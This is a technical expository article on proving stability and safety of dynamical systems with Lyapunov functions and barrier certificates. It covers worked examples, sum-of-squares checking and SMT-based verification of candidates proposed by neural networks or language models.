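# Learned Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates with formal checking

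## Stability, safety and the functions that certify them

A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to a fixed rule, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum or the position of a drone under its autopilot. Engineers usually want to know whether the system is stable, meaning it settles at the operating point they chose, and whether it is safe, meaning it stays out of states that would break something. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, illustrates the difference with an oven, which is stable if its temperature converges to the desired 200°F and safe if it never reaches 400°F.

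A Lyapunov function proves stability, and a barrier certificate proves safety. Each is a function of the system's state that satisfies a few inequalities, and for most nonlinear systems nobody has a general method for finding one. Researchers therefore train neural networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models, to produce candidate functions. A separate program then checks whether each candidate satisfies the inequalities.

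### Equilibria, trajectories and kinds of stability

The system has the form ẋ = f(x), where the state x is a list of n real numbers, ẋ is its rate of change, and the vector field f assigns a rate of change to every state. A trajectory is the path x(t) that the state follows from its starting value x(0). The theory assumes that f is regular enough for exactly one trajectory to start from each state. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. By convention, the equilibrium is at the origin, since a change of coordinates can always move it there.

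Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the standard definition of stability: for every ε > 0 there is an η > 0 such that any trajectory with ‖x(0)‖ < η satisfies ‖x(t)‖ < ε at all later times. A trajectory that starts close enough to the equilibrium therefore stays close, but it need not converge to it. The resting position of a frictionless pendulum is stable, for example, even though a small swing continues forever with the same amplitude. Asymptotic stability also requires nearby trajectories to converge to the equilibrium, as they do when the pendulum has friction. Exponential stability also bounds the rate of convergence, requiring the distance to the equilibrium to be at most C‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) for some positive constants C and λ.

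Each of these claims must specify which starting states it covers. In the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³, a state that starts at 0.9 converges to zero, but one that starts at 1.1 diverges to infinity, so the origin is only locally asymptotically stable. A global claim covers every starting state. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) keeps an older term between local and global, stability "in the large", for a claim about a particular open set around the origin.

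### Lyapunov's theorem

In 1892 Lyapunov showed how to prove stability without solving the differential equation. The method starts from a continuously differentiable function V of the state and its Lie derivative,

L_f V(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x),

which is the gradient of V times the vector field. By the chain rule, this number is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. Computing it takes V and f near the single state x, and no knowledge of where the trajectory goes next.

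Let D be an open region around the origin and let V(0) = 0. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, state the theorem in four strengths:

| Claim about the origin | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Stable | V > 0 and L_f V ≤ 0 at every state of D except the origin |
| Asymptotically stable | V > 0 and L_f V < 0 at every state of D except the origin |
| Exponentially stable | c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖² and L_f V(x) ≤ −c₃V(x) on D, with positive constants |
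| Globally asymptotically stable | V > 0 and L_f V < 0 at every state except the origin, and V(x) → ∞ as ‖x‖ → ∞ |

Most of what follows reuses this proof. Let ε be small enough that the ball of radius ε around the origin lies in D, and let m be the smallest value of V on the surface of that ball. V is positive away from the origin, so m is positive. V is also continuous and zero at the origin, so V < m on some smaller ball. A trajectory that starts in the smaller ball can never reach the surface of the larger one, because V would have to rise to m and it never increases, so the origin is stable. If V strictly decreases along the trajectory, it approaches some limit. If that limit were positive, the trajectory would stay in a bounded region away from the origin where L_f V is below some fixed negative number, and V would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to zero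 and the state tends to the origin.

The global version needs the extra condition that V grow without bound, a property called radial unboundedness. A textbook example shows why. Take V = x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + x₂² and the system

ẋ₁ = −6x₁/(1 + x₁²)² + 2x₂,  ẋ₂ = −2(x₁ + x₂)/(1 + x₁²)².

The Lie derivative is −12x₁²/(1 + x₁²)⁴ − 4x₂²/(1 + x₁²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But along the x₁-axis, V approaches 1 from below as |x₁| grows. The sublevel sets of V, the sets of states where V is at most some constant c, are therefore unbounded once c reaches 1, and a trajectory can go to infinity while V keeps decreasing. Every trajectory that starts to the right of x₁ = √2 and above the curve x₂ = 2/(x₁ − √2) does this. The origin is therefore asymptotically stable, but not globally.

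The theorem makes it possible to prove stability by checking individual states instead of trajectories. The definition of stability covers infinitely many trajectories over unlimited time. Nonlinear systems seldom have a formula for even one of these trajectories, and simulation can follow only finitely many for a finite time. The conditions on V each require an inequality to hold at every state x in a given set. These inequalities involve functions of n real variables, so one can try to prove them directly with algebra or a solver.

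### A worked case: the damped oscillator

A mass on a spring with friction obeys, in suitable units,

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂,

where x₁ is the displacement and x₂ the velocity. The natural choice for V is the mechanical energy, or twice the energy to avoid fractions: V = x₁² + x₂². It is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and grows without bound. Its Lie derivative is

L_f V = 2x₁·x₂ + 2x₂·(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂².

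This is never positive, so the origin is stable. But it is zero on the whole line x₂ = 0, not just at the origin, so the table's row for asymptotic stability does not apply. At (1, 0), for instance, the mass is momentarily at rest at the end of its swing, and friction dissipates no energy.

The oscillator does come to rest, however, and LaSalle's 1961 refinement can prove it. As Alfarano and colleagues state it, if V satisfies the non-strict conditions and grows without bound, every trajectory converges to the largest invariant set inside the set where L_f V = 0. (A set is invariant when no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves.) On the line x₂ = 0 the velocity changes at rate −x₁, so a trajectory at any point other than the origin leaves the line immediately. The largest invariant set is therefore the origin alone, and the oscillator is globally asymptotically stable.

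That extra argument is essential. Without friction, ẋ₂ = −x₁ and the same V has a Lie derivative of zero everywhere. V still proves stability, but the state circles the origin forever. El Mabsout wrongly infers from a non-increasing V that the system eventually reaches its target. A program that demands strict decrease would also be right to reject V = x₁² + x₂² for the damped oscillator, and the counterexample it would return, the state (1, 0), is enough to steer a search toward a better function.

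### The region of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of starting states from which every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. For ẋ = −x + x³, the largest one is the interval between −1 and 1. Engineers often want to find this set because it shows how large a disturbance the system can absorb.

Solvers mostly work on bounded sets, such as the box |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. Even if V is positive and decreasing throughout the box, trajectories can leave it, so the whole box need not be a region of attraction. For the oscillator, the Lie derivative at the corner (1, 1) is −2, so V is falling, but ẋ₁ = 1, so the trajectory leaves the box at once. V can fall as the trajectory leaves because it equals 2 at the corner and only 1 at the middle of each side. The conditions have not been checked outside the box. This oscillator's trajectory happens to come back, but if the vector field beyond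 the box were changed to push outward, every inequality on the box would still hold.

The remedy is to make the claim for a smaller region. V is at least 1 on all four sides of the box, so for any c < 1 the disc V ≤ c lies strictly inside it. A trajectory that starts in the disc cannot leave it, because V would have to increase. The trajectory therefore stays where the inequalities hold, and it converges, either because V strictly decreases or, for this particular V, by LaSalle's argument.

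Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, puts this into a form that a program can check. V must decrease strictly wherever V ≤ c in the chosen domain, except at the origin, and V must exceed c everywhere on the domain's boundary. The part of the domain where V ≤ c is then invariant, and all its trajectories converge. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) likewise requires a sublevel set that does not touch the boundary, and *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) warns explicitly that positivity and decrease are not enough without the boundary condition. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), however, call the entire domain the region of attraction when they state Lyapunov's theorem in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. Strict decrease justifies this for a bounded domain that no trajectory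 can leave, but the claim does not hold in general for a box chosen to suit a solver.

The correct claim applies to a smaller region. The disc covers at most π/4, or about 79 percent, of the box, and a sublevel set covers much less if the level curves of V fit the box badly. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) recovers some of the lost area by intersecting the box with a larger sublevel set, whereas earlier methods could use only sublevel sets wholly inside the box. Such an intersection can touch the sides of the box, so the proof also needs a condition that rules out trajectories leaving through them.

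### Barrier certificates

Safety asks for less than stability. A trajectory may go anywhere, and need never settle, as long as it avoids the unsafe states. Let X be the domain of interest, X₀ the set of starting states and X_u the set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a continuously differentiable function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state of X₀;
- B(x) < 0 at every state of X_u;
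- L_f B(x) > 0 at every state of X where B(x) = 0.

If such a B exists, no trajectory that starts in X₀ and stays in X can reach X_u. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, credits the definition to Prajna and Jadbabaie.

B can be pictured as the height of a landscape with sea level at zero. Every starting state is on land or on the shoreline, every unsafe state is under water, and the flow runs uphill everywhere along the shoreline. A trajectory that starts on land therefore cannot enter the sea, because it would have to cross the shoreline going downhill. Inland, it may climb or descend freely, so the derivative condition applies only where B = 0, whereas a Lyapunov function must decrease throughout its region. This method also avoids computing the set of states that the system can reach, which is the advantage that *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic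 Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* stresses for nonlinear and uncertain systems.

The last condition needs its strict inequality. Take ẋ = 1 on the real line, with starting states x ≤ −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1, and B = −x³. B has the required sign on both sets, and at x = 0, the only state where B = 0, the Lie derivative is −3x² = 0. If the condition used "≥ 0" instead of "> 0", this B would certify the system as safe even though every trajectory from a starting state reaches the unsafe set.

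Lyapunov functions yield barriers. If V strictly decreases along trajectories at every point of the level set V = c, then B = c − V is positive inside that level set, negative outside, and strictly increasing along trajectories on it. Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign, with barrier functions negative on the safe side, to show their similarity to Lyapunov functions, so readers have to check which convention a paper uses. For the damped oscillator, B = 1 − x₁² − x₂² narrowly fails the strict-increase condition because its Lie derivative, 2x₂², is zero at (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

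### Finding a controller along with the certificate

In control problems, the dynamics ẋ = f(x, u) also depend on an input u, such as a motor torque. The engineer chooses a controller π that sets u = π(x), and the certificate must hold for the closed loop ẋ = f(x, π(x)). The engineer can fix π first and then look for a certificate, but Dawson and colleagues describe a family of methods that learn both at once, using violations of the certificate conditions as the training signal for both.

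An example from Cao and colleagues shows what the controller contributes. The system is

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀,  ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁,

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe states form a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², whose shoreline is the unit circle, together with the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). The circle encloses the starting disc and misses the unsafe one, so the signs of B are easy to confirm. The flow on the circle is the hard part. With the inputs switched off, B falls at a rate of about 0.30 at the point (0.71, 0.71), so the proposed B is not a barrier certificate for the uncontrolled system. With the controller on, B rises there at about 1.04, and Cao and colleagues prove that it rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere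 on the circle.

Sometimes a weaker condition is enough. A control Lyapunov function requires only that at each state some admissible input decreases V, and an optimizer chooses that input while the system runs. Cao and colleagues instead verify each certificate against one specific controller.

### What converse theorems promise

Converse theorems show that large classes of stable systems have Lyapunov functions. Kellett traces these theorems from Lyapunov's own result for linear systems onward, and dates most of those for ordinary differential equations to before the end of the 1950s. Persidskii proved the first general one, for plain stability. Massera treated asymptotic stability, and by the mid-1950s he and Kurzweil had shown that a globally asymptotically stable equilibrium has an infinitely differentiable Lyapunov function even when f is only continuous. Both results required the stability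 to be uniform in time, which is automatic when f does not depend on time, and Massera's also assumed unique trajectories. For plain stability, V may have to depend on time even when f does not.

These proofs build V out of the trajectories themselves. Massera's function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(‖φ(τ, x)‖) dτ,

where φ(τ, x) is the state that the system reaches from x after time τ and α is a suitable scaling function. To evaluate this V at one state, one needs the entire future of that state, which is exactly the knowledge that Lyapunov's method was meant to do without. The theorems establish that V exists and, in the words of Alfarano and colleagues, "provide no clue" about how to find it. Kellett compares them to Shannon's channel coding theorem, which proved that good codes exist without constructing any and still gave engineers a standard to measure their codes against.

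Linear systems, unlike most others, have a general recipe for finding a Lyapunov function. For ẋ = Ax and any positive definite matrix Q, the origin is asymptotically stable exactly when the linear equation AᵀP + PA = −Q has a positive definite solution P, and then V = xᵀPx is a strict Lyapunov function. The damped oscillator is linear, so this method determines whether it is stable. Nonlinear systems mostly lack such recipes. Zubov's method characterizes a V that rises to 1 exactly at the boundary of the largest region of attraction, but finding that V requires solving a partial differential equation. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* trains a network to solve it approximately. Choosing the form of V in advance is also risky, because some globally stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

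Liu proves that a particular neural network architecture can represent strict Lyapunov functions whose invariant sublevel sets fill as much of the largest region of attraction as one likes. The proof covers systems in which, near the origin, one asymptotically stable term dominates and scales by a fixed power as the state shrinks. Anyone training such a network for these systems therefore knows that suitable weights exist, but not what they are. Liu also notes that satisfying the decrease condition at sampled states does not certify that a trained network is a Lyapunov function.

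The converse result for barrier certificates is weaker. Ratschan recalls that some safe systems have no barrier certificate, then proves that every robustly safe system has one, where robustly safe means that the system stays safe under any sufficiently small disturbance of the vector field. The proof requires that the set of safe states is bounded and that the starting and unsafe sets do not touch, even at their edges. Excluding systems that are safe but not robustly safe is a modest loss, because an engineer would hesitate to rely on a system that the slightest disturbance could make unsafe.

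### Proposer and checker

The converse theorems show that a valid V or B very often exists, but no general method produces one. Once someone writes down a function, a short list of inequalities determines whether it works. The task can therefore be split between a proposer and a checker. The proposer produces a candidate, which is an unchecked function V or B. Substituting the candidate into the theorem gives a list of proof obligations, each an inequality that must hold at every state in a stated set. The controlled system above has four: the controller stays within its input limits, B is non-negative on the starting disc, B is negative on the unsafe disc, and B increases on the circle. The checker then decides whether the obligations hold. The proposer can be a person, a trained network or a language model, and it can be wrong most of the time because the proof does not depend on its reliability.

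The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the checker. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid candidate, and complete if it accepts every valid one. Suppose a program tests an inequality at a million random states and accepts the candidate if it finds no violation. It is complete, because a valid candidate passes at every state, but it is not sound, because a violation may lie between the samples. A program that rejects every candidate is sound but not complete. Cao and colleagues use sampling only as a quick filter to discard bad candidates, and point out that passing it guarantees nothing. They also separate soundness into two requirements. The obligations must imply stability or safety, and the checker must establish that the obligations hold. They proved the implications in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program verifies every step.

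Real checkers are incomplete, if only because they run out of time. Alfarano and colleagues measured how often this happens by running two kinds of checker on Lyapunov functions that they knew to be correct. An SMT solver, which searches for a state that violates an inequality, accepted 82.6 percent of the functions when given ten minutes for each and 94.1 percent when given an hour. A sum-of-squares solver, which tries to rewrite a polynomial in a visibly non-negative form, accepted 89.6 percent and 95.3 percent. Every remaining case was a timeout rather than a rejection. The test did not measure soundness, because it included no invalid functions. Alfarano and colleagues count a timeout as a failure of the learned proposer, so their reported accuracies may be too low.

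## Checking polynomial candidates with sums of squares

If the vector field f and the candidate V are both polynomials, so is L_f V, and each proof obligation is to show that some polynomial has the right sign at every state or throughout a region. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, point out that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is non-negative is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm to stay fast on every instance as the number of variables grows. Sum-of-squares methods instead test a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

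### From a polynomial to a matrix

A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals q₁² + … + q_m² for some polynomials q₁, …, q_m. Writing a polynomial this way proves that it is never negative, and anyone can check the proof by expanding the squares and comparing coefficients.

Let p be a polynomial of degree 2d, and let z be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. Then p is SOS exactly when p = zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q that is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Q is called a Gram matrix of p. A positive semidefinite Q factors as LᵀL, so p = ‖Lz‖², which is the sum of the squares of the polynomials in the vector Lz.

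Parrilo and Lall (2003), in *Sum of Squares*, work through the example

p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴.

Every term has degree four, so z needs only the monomials x², y² and xy. Expanding zᵀQz and matching coefficients gives five linear equations:

q₁₁ = 2,  q₂₂ = 5,  2q₁₃ = 2,  2q₂₃ = 0,  q₃₃ + 2q₁₂ = −1.

The last equation has two unknowns because x²y² arises both as x² times y² and as the square of xy. One number is therefore free. Parrilo and Lall's solution has q₁₂ = −3 and q₃₃ = 5, so the rows of Q are (2, −3, 1), (−3, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5). This matrix is positive semidefinite and factors into

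p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

The values of q₁₂ that make Q positive semidefinite are those between −3 and about −0.77. With q₁₂ = 0, for example, the last equation gives q₃₃ = −1, and a matrix with a negative diagonal entry is not positive semidefinite, even though zᵀQz still equals p.

Finding such a matrix is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over positive semidefinite matrices whose entries satisfy linear equations. These matrices form a convex set that interior-point methods can search efficiently, although Q grows quickly with the number of variables ("Where the method stops scaling" gives the figures). SOSTOOLS, a free MATLAB toolbox, builds the equations, calls a semidefinite solver and converts the answer back into polynomials. Its user's guide, *SOSTOOLS* (Papachristodoulou, Prajna and colleagues, 2013), warns that a constraint written "≥ 0" in the toolbox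 always means "is SOS".

### Checking a given V and searching for one

*SOSOPT* (Seiler, 2013), the guide to a similar toolbox, distinguishes an SOS test, in which the polynomial is fixed, from an SOS feasibility problem, in which some of its coefficients are unknown. A learned proposer supplies a fixed polynomial candidate V, so the test is enough. The checker computes L_f V and tests whether V and −L_f V are both SOS.

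In the feasibility problem, the solver also finds V, which is written as a sum of monomials with unknown coefficients. L_f V is linear in those coefficients, because differentiating V and multiplying by the known f are both linear operations. The equations that connect the coefficients to the two Gram matrices are therefore linear too, so a single semidefinite program produces both V and its proof. For polynomial systems of modest size, this method is the established baseline for learned proposers.

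Parrilo and Lall demonstrate the search on a system due to Krstic,

ẋ = −x + (1 + x)y,  ẏ = −(1 + x)x.

SOSTOOLS finds

V = 6x² − 2xy + 8y² − 2y³ + 3x⁴ + 6x²y² + 3y⁴.

In the Lie derivative, all the terms of degree five cancel, which leaves

−L_f V = 10x² + 2xy + 2y² − 2x³ + 4x²y − 4xy² + 12x⁴ + 6x²y².

Both polynomials have Gram matrices with integer entries, so the proof can be redone by hand.

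An SOS polynomial may be zero away from the origin, but asymptotic stability requires strict inequalities. In this example the Gram matrices are positive definite, so vᵀQv > 0 for every nonzero v. Since x and y are entries of z, both polynomials are strictly positive except at the origin. Ahmadi and Parrilo note that interior-point solvers typically return strictly positive solutions like these. A user can also enforce strictness by testing V − ε‖x‖² instead of V, for some small ε > 0.

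### Adding a controller

Suppose the system is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u and the engineer wants to find a polynomial controller u = K(x) as well as V. The Lie derivative is then ∇V · (f + gK), which contains products of V's unknown coefficients with K's. The problem is therefore bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either set of coefficients when the other is fixed. It is no longer a semidefinite program, and the set of solutions may not be convex.

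The system ẋ₁ = u₁, ẋ₂ = u₂ shows the loss of convexity. The controller u₁ = −x₁ − 4x₂, u₂ = −x₂ works with V = x₁² + 5x₂², whose Lie derivative is −2(x₁ + 2x₂)² − 2x₂². By symmetry, u₁ = −x₁, u₂ = −4x₁ − x₂ works with V = 5x₁² + x₂². The average of these two controllers is u₁ = −x₁ − 2x₂, u₂ = −2x₁ − x₂, which moves any nonzero state with x₂ = −x₁ straight away from the origin. No V can prove stability for the averaged controller, so the set of solutions is not convex.

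A common workaround is to alternate between solving for K with V fixed and solving for V with K fixed. Each step is a semidefinite program, but the alternation can stall before it reaches a valid pair. Parrilo and Lall describe another method, due to Rantzer, that replaces V with a density function ρ satisfying ∇ · (ρ(f + gu)) > 0. This condition is linear in ρ and the product ρu, so a solver can find both and then divide ρu by ρ to recover u. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because it covers convergence from almost every starting state rather than all of them. A learned proposer that supplies both V and a polynomial K avoids this joint search, because with both fixed the check is an ordinary SOS test.

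### Claims about a region

Many claims hold only locally, so an SOS test over the whole space would correctly fail. A multiplier restricts the test to the relevant region. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, it is enough to find an SOS polynomial s, the multiplier, for which p − s·g is also SOS. Then p ≥ s·g everywhere, which makes p nonnegative where g ≥ 0 and still allows it to be negative where g < 0.

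The system ẋ = −x + x³ from the previous section makes a short example. With V = x², −L_f V = 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative for |x| > 1. To restrict the claim to x² ≤ c, take g = c − x² and the multiplier s = 2x². Then

−L_f V − s·g = 2x² − 2x⁴ − 2x²(c − x²) = 2(1 − c)x².

For c < 1 this is a positive multiple of a square, so V strictly decreases on the region except at the origin. The region is also a sublevel set of V, so it is a region of attraction. Since c can be arbitrarily close to 1, the proof covers the whole interval between −1 and 1.

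The same device handles barrier certificates. If the starting states are those with g₀ ≥ 0 and the unsafe states are those with g_u ≥ 0, it suffices that three polynomials are SOS for some small ε > 0:

- B − s₀g₀, with s₀ SOS;
- −B − s_u g_u − ε, with s_u SOS;
- L_f B + λB − ε, with λ any polynomial.

The multiplier λ may take either sign because λB vanishes on the set B = 0, where the third condition matters. For a fixed B, all three conditions are linear in the unknown multipliers. When B is also unknown, the product λB is bilinear unless the user fixes λ in advance. The same happens when the region is V ≤ c and both V and its multiplier are unknown.

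If the solver finds no multipliers, the claim may still be true. The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of real algebraic geometry, guarantees that every true claim of this kind has an algebraic proof of a more general form. However, Ahmadi and Parrilo describe the known bounds on the degrees of the polynomials in these proofs as "typically exponential in size".

### Valid candidates that are not sums of squares

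In 1888 Hilbert determined when "non-negative" and "SOS" mean the same thing. They coincide for polynomials in one variable, for polynomials of degree two, and for polynomials of degree four in two variables, but in no other combination of degree and number of variables. The first explicit example of the difference came from Motzkin almost eighty years later:

M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

M is non-negative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not SOS. If M = Σqᵢ², then setting y = 0 gives Σqᵢ(x, 0)² = 1, so no qᵢ contains a pure power of x. Setting x = 0 likewise rules out pure powers of y. Each qᵢ also has degree at most three, so it combines only 1, xy, x²y and xy². The x²y² term in qᵢ² can then come only from squaring the xy term, so the coefficient of x²y² in M would have to be a sum of squares of real numbers, which is impossible because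 that coefficient is −3.

A multiplier can solve this problem. Parrilo and Lall multiply M by x² + y² + 1, which is always positive, and write the product explicitly as a sum of five squares. This higher-degree SOS proof shows that M is non-negative.

SOS methods may still find Lyapunov functions even though such polynomials exist, because a system that has one Lyapunov function has many, and another might pass the test. Ahmadi and Parrilo therefore constructed a system in two variables for which V = ½(x² + y²) has −L_f V = M(x − 1, y − 1). This V proves global asymptotic stability by LaSalle's argument, since L_f V vanishes at only three states besides the origin and no trajectory stays at any of them, but an SOS checker cannot accept it. Other quadratics don't help, because every quadratic with a non-positive Lie derivative is a multiple of V. When Ahmadi and Parrilo raised the degree to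 four, SOSTOOLS found a Lyapunov function that passed both tests.

They also proved that raising the degree always works for two classes of systems. The first is homogeneous systems, in which every term of f has the same degree. If such a system has a homogeneous polynomial V with both V and −L_f V strictly positive away from the origin, then V^(2k+2) passes both SOS tests for some k. A similar result holds for systems in two variables under a mild condition on the leading terms of V. A checker that fails on a correct V in these classes could therefore retry with powers of V, though nobody knows in advance how large k must be.

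### Stable systems with no polynomial Lyapunov function

Raising the degree does not help if no polynomial V exists. In *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011), Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave a very simple example:

ẋ = −x + xy,  ẏ = −y.

The proof of stability uses a logarithm. With V = ln(1 + x²) + y²,

L_f V = 2x²(y − 1)/(1 + x²) − 2y² = −[x² + 2y² + x²y² + (x − xy)²]/(1 + x²),

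which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without bound, so the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

Ahmadi (2011), in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*, gives the proof that no polynomial can do the same. In the system's explicit solution, y decays as e^(−t), and x grows temporarily while y is large. A trajectory that starts at (k, αk), with k > 1 and α > 0, reaches the point (e^(α(k−1)), α) at time ln k. From (10, 10), for example, the state moves to about (8103, 1) before returning to the origin. A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second point than at the first. But as k grows, a polynomial increases exponentially at the second point and only polynomially at the first, so it eventually violates this requirement. (A polynomial may not depend on x along the line y = α, but this is possible for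 only finitely many values of α, so another α can be chosen.) The logarithm grows slowly enough that V falls from about 105 at (10, 10) to 19 at (8103, 1).

Ahmadi and El Khadir proved in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) that rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials, also fail on this system. A proposer restricted to polynomials or their quotients will therefore never find a global Lyapunov function for it, however well trained.

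The obstacle here is exponential growth far from the origin. Homogeneous systems look the same at every scale, and Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that stable ones always have polynomial Lyapunov functions. Together with their theorem about powers, this would have meant that SOS methods could in principle prove stability for every stable homogeneous system. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, refuted the conjecture in July 2026 with

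ẋ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³,  ẏ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³.

In polar coordinates the system is ṙ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ̇ = r². As the state circles the origin, its distance from it rises about 31-fold during one quarter-turn and falls about 700-fold during the next. The exponential factor in H = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) offsets these swings exactly, and the Lie derivative of H is −2r²H.

A polynomial cannot satisfy a decrease condition whose bound oscillates this much. On the unit circle, a homogeneous polynomial candidate of degree 2N becomes a positive function p(θ), and the decrease condition becomes g ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ, where g = p′/(2Np). The slack w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g is non-negative and averages 1, so its second Fourier coefficient, which measures oscillation twice per turn, has size at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the same coefficient of g has size below 1 for every degree. The two coefficients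 must add up to −5/2, but their sum has size below 2.

The system does have a rational Lyapunov function,

R = (x² + y²) · [(x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²)]⁵,

and clearing its denominators turns the decrease condition into the positivity of x⁶ + 7x⁴y² − 3x²y⁴ + y⁶. Hilbert's results make every non-negative homogeneous polynomial in two variables SOS, so an SOS checker could handle this R. The restriction to polynomial candidates is what causes the failure. Liu and Fitzsimmons used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to find the counterexample and draft the arguments, then checked them independently and published a Lean proof of the main result.

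Ahmadi and El Khadir showed that every asymptotically stable homogeneous polynomial system has a rational Lyapunov function, so a search through increasing degrees would eventually succeed on any stable system. Without a degree limit, the search would never end on a system that is not stable. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (October 2026) claims that no algorithm can decide stability for this class. If the claim holds, no algorithm can compute a sufficient limit from the system's coefficients, because testing every degree up to that limit would decide stability.

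### From a numerical solution to a proof

Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the Q they return satisfies the linear equations only approximately, and one of its eigenvalues may be slightly negative. In that case zᵀQz is a polynomial close to p, and the squares prove nothing about p itself. Parrilo and Lall's Gram matrix for p has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so a small error can make it negative. Changing q₁₂ from −3 to −3.0001 and q₃₃ from 5 to 5.0002 still satisfies all five equations, but the determinant becomes about −0.003 and the matrix is no longer positive semidefinite. These errors matter in practice, since some SOS-checked candidates later failed a strict recheck ("What an accepted certificate proves").

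The remedy is to convert Q into an exact matrix of rational numbers. Suppose that a solver returns q₁₂ = −2.0000003 and q₃₃ = 3.0000005 for the same p, with the other entries similarly close to whole numbers. Rounding gives the rows (2, −2, 1), (−2, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 3). These satisfy the five equations exactly, and the leading determinants are 2, 6 and 13, so the matrix is positive definite. Factoring it in rational arithmetic gives

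p = 2(x² − y² + ½xy)² + 3(y² + ⅓xy)² + (13/6)x²y².

This identity proves that p is non-negative. Anyone can check it by multiplying it out, so it no longer matters how the semidefinite solver obtained Q or how large its errors were. Only the exact arithmetic used in the check needs to be trusted.

Rounding usually upsets the linear equations slightly, so Peyrl and Parrilo's method then projects the rounded matrix onto the nearest one that satisfies them exactly. For a fixed p, the projection spreads the error in each coefficient evenly over the matrix entries that contribute to it, which keeps every entry rational. The result is still positive semidefinite if the smallest eigenvalue of the numerical Q was larger than the total change. In the example that eigenvalue is about 0.65, well above the total change. If V also came from the solver, its coefficients need rounding first, and the rounded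 V is then tested as a fixed candidate.

The method has no such room when every valid Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, or when V is valid only for exact values of its coefficients. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give an example of the latter:

ẋ₁ = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂,  ẋ₂ = −x₂³ − x₁⁶.

For V = c₀x₁² + c₁x₂² + c₂x₁x₂, the Lie derivative contains the term 2(c₀ − c₁)x₁⁶x₂, which dominates far from the origin and changes sign with x₂. V is therefore valid only if c₀ = c₁, and a similar argument shows that c₂ must be 0. For example, with c₀ = 1.000001, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, V increases at the state (2000, 1). A proposer that adjusts coefficients numerically is unlikely to hit the exact values, and samples near the origin would not reveal the error. Liu and Fitzsimmons derive such equalities symbolically before the numerical search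 begins. Here, that leaves V = c₁(x₁² + x₂²), which works for every positive c₁.

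## Checking neural candidates with SMT solvers and bound propagation

Sum-of-squares solvers require polynomials, but neurons usually apply a non-polynomial function such as tanh or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and many vector fields contain sines. Checkers for neural candidates instead search for a state that violates an obligation, or compute guaranteed bounds on an expression over a whole box of states.

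### Searching for a violation

An SMT solver takes a logical formula about numbers and decides whether any values of its variables satisfy it. The obligations for a candidate V on a domain D are that V > 0 and L_f V < 0 at every state except the origin. The checker negates them and gives the solver the formula

x ∈ D, x ≠ 0, and (V(x) ≤ 0 or L_f V(x) ≥ 0).

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", D contains no violating state, which proves both obligations. If it returns a state that satisfies the formula, that state is a counterexample, which can be confirmed by substituting it into the formula. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) splits the "or" into two queries and accepts V only when both are unsatisfiable.

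For the damped oscillator with V = x₁² + x₂², the second query can return the earlier counterexample (1, 0). With V = 3x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂², the Lie derivative is −2x₁² − 2x₂². Both queries are then unsatisfiable, so this V is a strict Lyapunov function.

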